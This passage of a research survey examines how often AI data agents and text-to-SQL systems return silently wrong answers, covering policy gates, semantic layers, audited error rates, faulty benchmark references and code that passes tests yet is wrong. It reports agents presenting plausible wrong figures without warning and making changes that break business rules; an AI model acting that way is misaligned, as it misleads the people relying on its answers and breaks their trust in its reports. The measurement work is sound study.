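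| Domain | Gate | Changes that broke a rule | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Off | 66.3% | 39.2% |
| Airline | On | 2.6% | 47.6% |
| Retail | Off | 30.8% | 52.4% |
| Retail | On | 6.9% | 50.2% |

The violation rates are based on the assumption that the customer must confirm every change separately. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates without gates fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail. Under either assumption, the gates remove most violations, but about half the runs still fail.

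Yu and colleagues don't sort the failed runs by cause, but their totals give a minimum for how many contained no measured violation. With the gate on, 131 of 250 airline runs failed, and only three changes in all the runs broke a measured rule, so at least 128 of the failed runs contained no measured violation. The same calculation for retail gives at least 198 of 227 failed runs.

Some of these failures came from blocking and were visible. In one, a booking failed on a formatting error. The gate blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation, and the agent apologised and handed the customer to a human. Another rule blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allows. But blocking can't explain every failure. The ungated agent was already failing most airline runs, and Yu and colleagues found no drop in success from adding the gate on tasks where it never blocked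 anything. They don't report how many of the remaining failures were wrong changes that looked like normal completions.

A run can also succeed without changing the database. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the gate raised airline success from 22.8% to 46.8%, while the agent made only 28 changes in 250 gated runs. At least 89 of its 117 successful runs therefore left the database unchanged, which is the right outcome when a customer asks for something the policy forbids. In retail without a gate, by contrast, 52 of Gemma's 239 successful runs broke a measured rule along the way.

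The best evidence that gates can prevent silent errors comes from *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), which tested GPT-4o mini, an older small model, on the same airline benchmark. In 78% of the model's failures, the database ended in the wrong state and no tool reported an error. For example, the cancellation tool can cancel a booking even when the airline's policy forbids it.

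Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates that read the stored records before allowing a change. With the gates, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat with new random seeds showed a similar gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. In one task, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16.

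This works because the gate can use the database to check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation under the airline's policy. When it doesn't, the right outcome is to leave the booking alone. The sales manager's inflated revenue breaks no comparable rule unless someone has written one about how to add up orders.

Even on this benchmark, many errors got past the gates. On 24 of the 50 tasks, no gate blocked anything, and 58 of the 120 runs on those tasks failed. On the other 26 tasks, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so about two-thirds of the runs still failed. On one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

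The gates also varied in quality. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were, a precision of 5%. Extra gates didn't improve results in retail, where the shop's tools already enforce many of their own rules. The airline gain may be somewhat smaller on new tasks, because Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same 50 tasks throughout. The stronger GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they tested it only once.

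### What written definitions change

In data analysis, a *semantic layer* can supply some of the rules that the airline policy does for bookings. It is a maintained set of definitions that specify how to compute each business measure. It can be a document the model reads, or software that turns a request for a named measure into SQL.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested the document form. Both authors work at Cube, which makes semantic-layer software. They gave three models 100 questions about a sample retail database, first with only the table structure and then with an added document of about 9,000 characters. One question proved unusable, leaving 99.

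| Model | Correct without document | Correct with document | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document mostly corrected errors that a table list or read-only rule would let through. The inventory table, for example, records the stock on hand each day. Without the document, models often added up the daily figures and reported about 1,000 times the real stock. Nothing in the table structure showed that "sales" meant online sales by default.

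About 31% of the answers were still wrong with the document. Many of the questions that models got wrong needed statistics that the document didn't define, such as percentiles and correlations, or long queries with several steps. Some were ambiguous. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance. The analyst who wrote the document knew the dataset but hadn't seen the final questions. A Claude model graded the answers.

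A document makes a right answer more likely, but the model can still ignore it or guess when the document lacks a definition. Software that accepts only defined measures, called a semantic layer, can return an error instead. *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) compares this approach with models that write SQL directly and concludes that the two "fail in very different ways". Ganz and Perigaud work at dbt Labs, which makes a semantic layer. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev's summary of the results, failures with the layer were usually refusals, while failures with direct SQL were wrong numbers presented with confidence.

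The semantic layer refused questions that its definitions didn't cover. Three of the 11 questions in dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* need joins that the layer can't express. According to dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)*, the layer scored 0% on those questions with every model, while models writing their own SQL were sometimes right. When dbt Labs extended the definitions, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 100% through the layer and 84.1% with direct SQL.

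Ye's data contract shows the same trade-off. Ye turned the contract's formulas into ready-made database views, which gave the correct answer on all 176 hard tasks they covered and no answer on the rest. Agents that read the same formulas and wrote their own queries got 61% to 95% of those 176 tasks right, depending on the model.

Refusals are less reliable when they depend on the model's judgment. GROUND instructs the model to decline questions about undefined measures, but its software can't always detect when the model has invented one. When Pillai asked for a "year-over-year change" that the definitions didn't include, Opus 4.8 wrote its own formula in all three runs.

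In the shop with two orders, a layer that defines revenue as the sum of order amounts, counting each order once, would return the correct $300. If the manager asked for revenue by product, a strict layer without that breakdown would return an error, while a model writing its own SQL might credit the full $100 order to each of the lamp, the bulb and the cable. But if the manager wanted revenue after refunds and the layer defined it before refunds, the layer would return the same wrong figure every time.

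## How often data agents give wrong answers without warning

An accuracy score counts a crash, a refusal and a wrong total as the same kind of failure, so the sales manager can't use it to judge how far to trust the figures that are delivered. Two other measures are more useful, but people often confuse them. One is the share of errors that are silent. The other is the *silent-error rate*, the share of delivered answers that are silently wrong.

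Suppose the shop's agent gets 100 questions. It answers 90 correctly, crashes on 2 and returns a wrong number without warning on 8. Eight of its 10 errors are silent, or 80%. The manager received 98 answers and 8 of them were silently wrong, so the silent-error rate is 8.2%. If *S* is the number of silent errors, *F* the number of failures of every kind and *D* the number of delivered answers, then:

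- share of errors that are silent = *S* / *F*
- silent-error rate = *S* / *D*

The share of errors that are silent and the silent-error rate can move in opposite directions. If engineers repair both crashes and the agent then answers those questions correctly, the share rises from 80% to 100%, while the rate falls slightly, to 8%. The share matters to someone deciding whether error messages are enough to find the failures, but the manager needs the silent-error rate.

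### Two rates from one audit

The audit by Yan and colleagues gives enough counts to work out both rates from the same runs. They tested DS-STAR, an agent that studies the files it is given and repeatedly checks its own plan as it works. It ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with randomness turned down to the minimum and at most 25 rounds of decisions per task. The 1,054 tasks came from three benchmarks:

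- **KramaBench** has 104 tasks over mixed collections of files in six fields, including archaeology, law and wildfires.
- **DA-Code** has 500 tasks in data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis.
- **DABStep** has the 450 questions about payments and fees that Ye also used.

DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. The audit counted 405 of these failures (69.8%) as silent errors, meaning that the agent delivered a normal-looking result and reported no failure. The agent delivered nothing on 84 tasks and an answer on the other 970, so 41.8% of its delivered answers (405 of 970) were silent errors.

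If all 84 tasks without a delivery scored zero, another 91 runs delivered something and still scored zero, but the paper classes them as "other failures" rather than silent errors. With those included, 51% of the delivered answers scored zero.

Each silent error received one main label out of five. Wrong scope or selection, such as using the wrong files or rows, affected 17.6% of delivered answers. Wrong transformations, which change or combine the data incorrectly, affected 12.4%. Wrong calculations, wrong outputs, and fabricated or unsupported data together affected about 12%. In one of the paper's examples, an agent lost a whole year of data by joining two tables with an inner join. The join ran normally, as it did in the example of the app users who had never started a feature.

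The mix of errors differs on other tasks. hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents* summarises results from the Data Agent Benchmark, which splits each task's data across at least two database systems with inconsistent keys. Most failures came from wrong plans and faulty implementations, and fewer from selecting the wrong data. Agents often kept to their initial plan after the data had contradicted it. Part of the difference may come from labelling, since one reviewer could classify a bad filter as a selection error and another as an implementation error.

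Yan and colleagues don't say who labelled the runs or whether a second reviewer would have agreed, so the boundary between a silent error and an "other failure" is uncertain. The audit also covered only runs that scored zero. Across the three benchmarks, 474 DS-STAR runs scored above zero, but their scores add up to only 430 to 440 full marks, so dozens of runs must have earned partial credit. Any silent errors in those runs are missing from the 405.

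The result also depends heavily on DABStep, whose questions are about payments and fees. DS-STAR got 32.9% of them right, so they account for about 302 of the 580 failures. A company with simpler rules might see a lower rate from the same agent.

Of the six existing agents in the study, DS-STAR had the lowest combined share of tasks that ended in a silent error or no answer, at 46.4%. The highest was 83.0%. RADAR, the system that Yan and colleagues built, had a silent-error rate of 28.1% with the same model.

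### Why so few wrong queries fail to run

*ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding wrong SQL queries. The simplest was to run each query and flag it if the database returned an error. This method raised no false alarms, but it found only 2.95% of the wrong queries.

The queries came from GPT-4o, an older model, which answered the 1,534 questions in BIRD's public development set. It got 55.87% right and 677 wrong. About 20 of the 677 wrong queries failed to run, and the other 657 or so returned a result. Adding fixed rules that compared each query with the question and the table structure raised the share of wrong queries found to 6.5%, or about 44.

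Database error messages reveal 2.95% of errors, so the remaining 97% is the figure to compare with DS-STAR's 69.8%.

The two figures still differ by 27 points, partly because a single query returns something once the database accepts it, so it has few ways to fail visibly. DS-STAR has to find files, write code over several rounds and submit a result, and it can stop before finishing any of those stages. The definition of a silent error also differs. Hong and colleagues' test counts an empty table as a result, though a person expecting a revenue figure would probably question it. The DS-STAR audit counted an error as silent only if the output looked normal.

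But the silent-error rates are almost the same. If every query that ran counts as a delivered answer, GPT-4o's rate on BIRD is 657 / 1,514, or 43.4%. The table also includes the agent for Chicago's crime database. Its eight refusals count as failures but not as delivered answers.

| System | Questions | Failures | Delivered answers | Silent errors | Share of errors that are silent | Silent-error rate |
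|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-STAR, three benchmarks | 1,054 | 580 | 970 | 405 | 69.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o, BIRD | 1,534 | 677 | 1,514 | 657 | 97.0% | 43.4% |
| Chicago agent | 96 | 12–14 | 88 | 4–6 | 33–43% | 5–7% |

The first two rates match by coincidence, since the models and tasks have little in common. A far larger share of GPT-4o's errors than of DS-STAR's were silent, yet a user of either would have received about the same proportion of silently wrong results. The share of errors that are silent is therefore a poor guide to how often users receive them. Some of the 657 may be right, because BIRD's reference answers contain mistakes.

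### Error rates inside companies

Unlike benchmark questions, which come with a fixed database and a known answer, most questions in a company have no answer key, and the tables and definitions keep changing. Anthropic (2026) describes how its data team runs an agent under these conditions. Claude now handles 95% of the company's business-analytics questions, with about 95% accuracy overall.

The team attributes the overwhelming majority of wrong answers to three causes:

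- **Ambiguous concepts.** The agent can't tell which of many plausible fields matches the question. A request for "active users" leaves open which actions count as activity, whether to include fraudulent accounts and how far back to look.
- **Stale information.** Tables and business definitions change, and the agent works from an old description.
- **Failed retrieval.** The right definition exists, with good notes, but the agent doesn't find it among possibly millions of fields.

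Anthropic gives no count for each cause, but the team's instructions tell the agent that the main source of wrong answers is writing a new filter for a group of users or accounts when the company already maintains a standard one. Wrong filters were also the largest category in Liu and colleagues' breakdown of errors on Spider-Realistic.

Most of the accuracy depends on what the team calls *skills*, folders of text files that the agent reads when it needs them. The files cover which sources to try first, what one row of each table represents, which filters every query needs and which mistakes a senior analyst would warn about. Claude never got more than 21% of the team's test questions right without skills. With them, it consistently scored above 95% overall and often around 99% in some areas of the business.

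The gain did not last by itself. After launch, accuracy on the test questions fell from about 95% to about 65% over a month, because the skills described tables that were changing every day. Wrong answers became about seven times as common. Some outdated skills cause visible failures, for example when a query asks for a renamed column. But if only the definition of a measure has changed, the old query still reads permitted tables and returns a number based on the old definition, without an error.

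The team now keeps the skills in the same repository as the code that builds the tables, and an automatic check flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't also change the skills. About 90% of changes to the data model now include a change to a skill.

More information doesn't help if the agent can't connect it to the question. In one experiment, the team let Claude search thousands of files of past SQL from dashboards and analysts' notebooks, and confirmed from the transcripts that it read them before answering. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. For about 80% of the questions Claude got wrong, the files contained the answer. Ye's agents had a similar problem with the fee manual.

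Written definitions can also reproduce the ambiguities they are meant to resolve. This happened when the team had a model generate definitions from raw tables and old queries. The definitions looked plausible, but accuracy was worse than with a smaller set that people maintained. Three successive rounds of additions to the skills also lowered accuracy as the files grew longer.

Claude wrote many of the test questions behind the 95% figure, some from existing dashboards, with people validating the result, and others from documents about the business. The team also uses these questions to decide which changes to the skills to keep, so the skills may work better on the tests than on new questions. Anthropic warns that such tests don't measure performance in real use and that even a perfect score would not rule out wrong answers.

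The account also doesn't separate wrong answers that came with a warning from those that didn't. On the test questions, the silent-error rate could have been as high as 5% with fresh skills and 35% with stale ones, but Anthropic didn't measure it.

The team says it does not yet have a robust way to catch wrong answers that look plausible and that nobody objects to. It does have partial measures. Every answer ends with a note on where the data came from and how fresh it is, a second AI reviewer challenges draft answers, a person must approve anything meant for the company's leaders, and a daily test compares the most important figures with official dashboards.

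In a follow-up, *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, Peng and Zhao (2026) describe what changed when the agent moved to Slack, the chat tool that the rest of Anthropic uses. In one data channel, it answered more than 75% of the questions people posted over a month, even when nobody had addressed it. A colleague in the chat may see only one or two figures, without the trend lines and related measures that might expose a strange number to an analyst looking at a dashboard. Peng and Zhao expect people to accept a confident wrong answer about data they rarely look at. The agent now rereads its skills at the start of every conversation to avoid following stale instructions.

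The team publishes no new error rate. Between tests, it tracks how often people give an answer a thumbs-down or reply with a correction. This is a reasonable way to find errors that people notice, but someone who believes a wrong number has no reason to complain. A drop in complaints could mean that accuracy improved or that people stopped checking.

The team found a second measure more useful in practice, the share of queries that use the company's approved definitions. It doesn't depend on anyone spotting a wrong answer. When it drops in one area of the business, usually either a skill has gone out of date or people have started asking about something the definitions don't cover.

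Kolli and colleagues' tests of a marketplace agent show how much an error rate depends on what the evaluators check. On the finance questions, all 30 runs of the more capable version ended with a complete and plausible answer, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have found little wrong. In 27 of those runs, however, the agent skipped the breakdown that the company's experts required, such as splitting a change in revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project. Not all 27 contained a wrong number, but a reviewer who checked the method would have rejected them.

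In the same study, the rate of contradictions between the query result and the written answer depends on which runs are counted. Over all runs, the rate was slightly higher for the more capable version. But the less capable version returned real data in only 21% of its runs (about 32), compared with 73% (about 110) for the more capable one. If all the contradictions came from runs that returned real data, about 25% of the less capable version's data answers contradicted their own query result, compared with 10% for the more capable version.

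### What current benchmark scores imply

Few benchmarks count silent errors, but an ordinary score still shows the highest the silent-error rate could be. The rate can't exceed the share of questions the system failed, and it equals that share only if every failure is silent. GPT-4o failed 44.1% of the BIRD questions and had a silent-error rate of 43.4%, very close to the maximum. DS-STAR failed 55% of its tasks and had a silent-error rate of 41.8%.

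| Benchmark | High recent score | Ceiling on the silent-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 90.3%, Native mini | 9.7% |
| DABStep, hard tasks | 77.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol with Ye's data contract | 22.6% |
| BIRD, single-model track | 76.1%, Google Cloud | 23.9% |
| Spider 2.0-Lite, models compared by Interfaze | 52.9%, Interfaze-1 | 47.1% |
| Argo-Bench | 34.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.2% |

The highest score comes from XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, a benchmark built from real business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. A correct query can exceed 100 lines. By May 2026, an agent called Native mini had correctly answered 90.31% of the 547 questions in the benchmark's Snow version. When the lab introduced Spider 2.0, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.1% of the tasks.

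That progress may overstate how well the leading agents would do on an unfamiliar database. XLANG Lab published the answers in December 2024 so that teams could grade their own systems. A team can therefore adjust its agent until it does well on these questions, which it couldn't do with a company's own questions.

Scores are much lower in Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite*, a ranking of models on a version of the benchmark that also has 547 questions, but across three database systems. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50.6% and GPT-5.4 Mini 26.7%. Interfaze's own model came first, which is a reason for some caution about its lead over Sonnet 5. The gap between these scores and the 90% on Snow is too large to come from the choice of model alone. The top teams on the Snow leaderboard submit agents built for the task.

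Google Cloud announced a record score of 76.13% on the BIRD benchmark's single-model track, which limits the extra software that teams may use around the model. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on the benchmark.

DABStep has no complete official record of recent progress. At its launch in February 2025, Adyen, the payments company that helped build it, reported that the best agents scored 16%. By January 2026, Wizwand's *Data Analysis on DABStep hard*, a collection of published scores, listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 37.04% on the hard tasks. According to Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, the organisers have stopped validating new entries because a second version is coming. Ye reported the 77.4% in the table, which is not an official score and may be a few points too high.

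The strongest models in the table were tested on the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's silent-error rate on Argo-Bench, the simulated delivery platform, is unknown, but most of the wrong answers that Tomitsuka and colleagues examined closely were complete, plausible figures.

### Why the rates vary so much

Question difficulty can change the rate more than anything else. With the same model and data, DS-STAR got 86.1% of DABStep's easy questions right and 22.8% of the hard ones. Its silent-error rate could therefore be as high as 14% on the easy questions and 77% on the hard ones. According to XLANG Lab, GPT-4o showed a similar drop between benchmarks, solving 86.6% of the original Spider and 10.1% of Spider 2.0. A company's average rate depends on how many of its questions are simple lookups. Human experts also find hard questions difficult, and scored 0.768 out of 1 on KramaBench.

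Documentation can matter almost as much, as it did for the agents that Anthropic and Ye tested. The effect is smaller in BIRD, where many questions come with a hint about the data, such as that a loan requires an account of type "OWNER". BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* lists two May 2024 scores for one IBM system, 67.86% with the hints and 57.13% without them. A benchmark that supplies such hints will underestimate the errors at a company that has never written this information down.

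An agent's score is hard to predict from its model alone. Claude 4 Sonnet appears three times on the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard, with scores of 25.78%, 38.39% and 61.43%, depending on the agent software around it. In Yan and colleagues' tests, seven agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored between 0.5% and 47.1% on DABStep's hard tasks. Changing the model inside DS-STAR made a smaller difference on KramaBench, where the agent scored 0.359 with GPT-4.1 mini, 0.484 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.530 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

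A more capable model can also turn visible failures into silent ones. The weaker version of the marketplace agent often refused early, and the stronger version never did. Many of the new answers were useful, but each question the agent used to refuse became another chance to give a wrong number. A fair comparison of two models therefore needs both their silent-error rates and the share of questions they answered.

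The measured error rate can be higher than the rate at which people are misled, because some scoring rules are strict. DABStep accepts one answer per question and requires a nearly exact match, so a list of 20 fees with one missing scores zero. That is too strict for some uses, but an accountant might also count that list as wrong. Some text-to-SQL scoring rejects results with a harmless extra column.

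The reference answers can also change the measured rate. In September 2023, the BIRD team corrected the errors it had found in its development set. With the same models, ChatGPT's score rose from 37.22% to 42.24% and GPT-4's from 46.35% to 49.15%.

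## Errors in the reference answers used for counting

Correcting the reference answers can change a text-to-SQL score because the scoring software compares each generated query with a reference query, usually written by a person. It runs both on the same database and counts the generated query as correct if the results match. *Execution accuracy* is the share of questions that pass this check. The check can accept a wrong query or reject a correct one.

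Suppose a benchmark asks for the shop's total revenue, and each order in its test database has only one item:

| order_id | amount | item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | lamp |
| 2 | $200 | chair |

The reference query adds up the orders and returns $300. The faulty query from earlier joins orders to items first, but no order appears twice, so it also returns $300 and passes. If order 1 also contained a bulb, the reference query would still return $300, but the faulty one would return $400.

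Such accidents are more likely when the data is sparse. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that many different wrong queries return an empty table, so they match a reference that also returns nothing. BIRD's scorer also ignores duplicate rows, which lets even more wrong queries match.

A correct query can be counted as wrong if the reference query is wrong. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question asks for the average salary in the sales department, but the reference query averages everyone's salary. A model's query that correctly included only the sales staff therefore did not match the reference.

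Some questions have two defensible answers. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) discusses a BIRD question about how many of the male patients tested between 1995 and 1997 and then diagnosed with Behçet's disease did not stay in hospital. One query counts examinations, which a manager studying the hospital's workload might want, and another counts patients, which a researcher might want. Both queries return 2 on BIRD's database, so both pass. If one of those patients had been examined again, the results would differ and the scorer would reject the query that did not match the annotator's reading.

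### How many references are wrong

The most detailed audit is *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, by Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026). Their agent, built on OpenAI's o3 model, tests a reference query one part at a time by running its own queries on the database, then writes a report. Two of the four researchers independently checked every reference the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreement. They then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases and added errors from an earlier audit of BIRD.

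They found faults in 263 of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%), a subset of BIRD's development set. In Spider 2.0-Snow, they found faults in 76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries (62.8%). A question can have more than one type of fault:

| Fault | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't match the wording | The question excludes the end points of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
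| Query misreads the tables or data | An event's budget is spread over several rows, but the query doesn't add them up | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong subject knowledge | The annotator treats "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

In four of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions, the reference query itself contained a fan-out. An agent that avoided the mistake could lose the point.

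These percentages count faulty references, not questions scored incorrectly. Jin and colleagues count a BIRD reference as faulty if it calculates a patient's age by subtracting one year from another, even though the benchmark's hint gives that formula. An agent that follows the hint will still match the reference. Other faults affect only the format. On seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions, for example, an answer is accepted only if it omits certain quotation marks, a requirement missing from the questions. XLANG Lab updated the Spider 2.0 references in October 2025, after the audit, so the 62.8% may not apply to the references used for more recent scores.

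Other counts for BIRD are lower but still large. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 68 of 200 questions (34%) drawn at random from the development set. The BIRD team released another corrected version in November 2025, but it left 47 of the 68 unchanged. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a separate effort that corrected 412 questions, about 27% of the set.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated the rate for the whole November 2025 version, using software that flags suspicious references. It flagged 37.2% of them. On the 200 questions that people had checked, it caught 86% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones. If *e* is the true share of faulty references, then:

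0.372 = 0.86*e* + 0.09(1 − *e*)

This gives an *e* of about 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. The same method gives about 27% for the original Spider benchmark.

Earlier audits of the two benchmarks reported error rates from 7% to over 50%. The choice of questions explains only part of this range. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of the 100 questions they sampled at random from BIRD's development set, while Zhou and colleagues found 34% of their own sample faulty. Some of that gap could be chance, but each team also had to decide for itself when a loosely worded question counts as faulty.

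### What happened when the references were corrected

Jin and colleagues ran 16 open-source agents on those 100 questions before and after the corrections. Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. The relative changes ranged from −7% to +31%.

An agent called CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. SFT CodeS-15B lost the most, falling from 56% to 52%. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh. Another agent, GSR, improved slightly but dropped from fourth to 13th because most of the others gained more.

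On average, 16.4 of an agent's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 changed from right to wrong, a net gain of 8.4 points. Corrected references explain only part of this change. Of the 26 CHESS answers that became right, 12 were on questions where the researchers had changed only the reference query. In 11 of those 12, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected reference, so the benchmark had marked a right answer wrong. For the other 14 of the 26, the researchers had also rewritten the question or its hint, and CHESS may have done better because the task was clearer.

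A common annotator mistake was leaving out DISTINCT when counting, so that the query counted the same thing more than once. This accounted for five of the 12 CHESS answers. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake on two of those five questions and got credit for both until the researchers corrected the references.

For six questions, the researchers also had to change the data. One asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and text sorting compares the first characters, so it puts "11:00" before "2:05". The reference query sorted the times this way, but the existing data didn't expose the mistake. The researchers fixed the query and added an invented driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes, so that a query with the same fault would fail.

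The agents' ranking on the original 100 questions correlated strongly with their ranking on the full development set (0.85) but only weakly with their ranking on the corrected questions (0.32). With 16 agents, a correlation of 0.32 could be due to chance. Each of the 100 questions is worth a full point, so a few answers can move an agent several places. For the full set, Zhou and colleagues calculate that a lead of less than about five points is unreliable, which means that the top system can't be separated from the next 20. They assume the worst case for how corrections would affect scores, so the real threshold may be lower.

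### Testing on several databases

Researchers have long known that wrong queries can pass on a single database. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, proposed running each pair of queries on a collection of databases with the same tables but different data. If *S* is the collection, *q* the generated query and *g* the reference, then *q* passes only if:

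*q*(*w*) = *g*(*w*) for every database *w* in *S*

Adding a database can therefore make a passing query fail, but it can never make a failing query pass.

The databases have to contain the right cases, because a query for people aged 34 or over and a query for people over 34 give the same result unless someone is exactly 34. To find such databases, Zhong and colleagues made an average of 94 altered versions of each reference query, with small changes such as replacing "at least" with "more than" or dropping a condition. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each set of tables and kept a database only if an altered query and the original gave different results on it but the same results on every database already kept. The final collections averaged 42 databases per question.

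A test of 21 systems on Spider found that checking on only the original database overstated accuracy by 6.5 points on average and by 9.0 for the worst-affected system. On the hardest questions, the average overstatement was 11.0 points. Checking on random data can also cause errors, because the data can be unrealistic. In a table of basketball results, for example, one acceptable query could find the winners by comparing scores, and another by reading a column that records who won. A random database might record a win for the team with fewer points, in which case the two queries would disagree and one would be marked wrong.

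Klopfenstein and colleagues take the idea further with SpotIt, which searches for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which the two queries give different results. It translates both queries into logical constraints for a solver, then runs the queries on any database the solver finds to confirm the difference. Ten systems lost between 10 and 14 points on BIRD under this check. The leader, a version of CSC-SQL, fell from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth.

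Most of those lost points probably come from faulty references rather than errors by the systems. The researchers examined 50 of the CSC-SQL queries that SpotIt had shown to differ from their references. The reference was at fault in most cases, while the generated query was wrong in 26% and the question was ambiguous in 10%. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the original check and failed the stricter one. The reference was faulty in 31 of these and the question was ambiguous in three, which leaves two where the systems were wrong.

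One question, for example, asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query should exclude two codes for normal results, but a mistake in its condition makes it exclude only one. All ten systems wrote queries that differ from it. On BIRD's database, the reference and a correct query return the same date, so the correct query passes. SpotIt finds a database where they return different dates, so the correct query counts as wrong.

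### Right answers from faulty computations

Dutta and Moharir turned their checks of the computations behind correct answers into a rate:

CAIT rate = correct answers with an invalid computation / all correct answers

CAIT stands for "Correct Answer / Invalid Trace", where the trace is the record of the computation. The study used 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev and tested three prompts. The plain prompt asked only for SQL, the second asked for a short summary of the operations first, and the third asked for a structured plan first.

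| Prompt | Correct answers | Failed the checks | CAIT rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL only | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | 31.5–76.9% |
| Summary first | 22 | 13 | 59.1% | 36.4–79.3% |
| Plan first | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 25.6–67.2% |

With so few correct answers, the intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so the results don't show that any prompt is better on this measure.

The rates also depend on the checking software. It breaks the reference query into tables, joins, filters, groupings and other operations, and looks for important differences in the generated query. But two queries can differ in structure and always return the same result, as when the shop's electronics orders are selected with EXISTS or with IN. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their software may flag a valid rewrite when it can't establish that the two queries are equivalent, and they warn against reading the CAIT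 rate as the share of wrong queries.

The software also uses BIRD's reference queries as its standard. Jin and colleagues found faults in more than half of the Mini-Dev questions, so some computations may have failed the checks because they were better than the reference.

SpotIt gives a firmer figure for a different system, because it has to produce a database on which the generated query and the reference query return different results. It did so for 207 (19%) of the 1,094 CSC-SQL queries that had passed on BIRD's own data, though some of those 207 queries were right.

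### What a reliable count needs

Testing on one database makes published error rates too low, because some wrong queries pass. A wrong reference answer makes the rate too high for a system that answers correctly and too low for one that repeats the annotator's mistake. Ambiguous questions mostly make rates too high, because the scorer accepts only one reading.

In the experiment with 16 agents, errors in the reference answers raised the average measured error rate by a net 8.4 points. The same correction would lower GPT-4o's silent-error rate on BIRD from 43.4% to about 35%. But the reference errors lowered the measured rate for four of the agents, so the average is a poor correction for any particular system.

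A better count would take a random sample of questions and have at least two people independently judge whether each answer is right, instead of whether it matches a reference. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, two PhD students reviewed 298 BIRD questions and disagreed on about one in seven, and two professors settled those cases. Reviewers also need a rule for ambiguous questions, such as accepting every reasonable reading or rewording the question before the test. Running the queries on several databases would help find mistakes that don't show up on the current data, as long as someone checks whether the query or the reference caused each mismatch.

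The sample has to be fairly large. With 200 questions and an error rate near 34%, the margin of error is about seven points either way, which is too wide to separate most leading systems. Using simulated data, as Argo-Bench does, avoids some of this work, but questions about the data can still be ambiguous. To get a silent-error rate from any of these counts, reviewers must also record which wrong answers came with a warning.

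## Generated code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Generated code is usually accepted if it passes a test suite. A suite checks only a few of the possible inputs, so code that gives wrong results only on the others still passes.

Suppose the shop ships orders of $50 or more for free and charges $5 for smaller ones. An AI system writes this function:

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
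        return 0
    return 5
```

The suite contains three tests:

| Order total | Expected charge | Charge returned |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $5 | $5 |
| $80 | $0 | $0 |
| $120 | $0 | $0 |

All three tests pass, but a customer who spends exactly $50 pays $5, because the function uses "more than" where the shop's rule is "at least". Nothing crashes and no warning appears, so this is a silent error. Measuring *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, wouldn't reveal it, because the tests run every line of the function and coverage is 100%.

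Most research in this area is on patches, which are changes to existing code. If a team uses every patch that passes its tests, the share of those patches that are wrong corresponds to a data agent's silent-error rate.

### Real changes rewritten by models

Open-source projects record each change to their code as a commit, with a message describing it. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested models on 212 commits from eight C projects, including the video software FFmpeg; 187 fixed a bug and 25 added a small feature. For each commit, the researchers gave a model the file from before the change, the commit message, and the name of the function to fix or write. They then used the model's function in place of the human-written one. Each model had one attempt and saw no test results.

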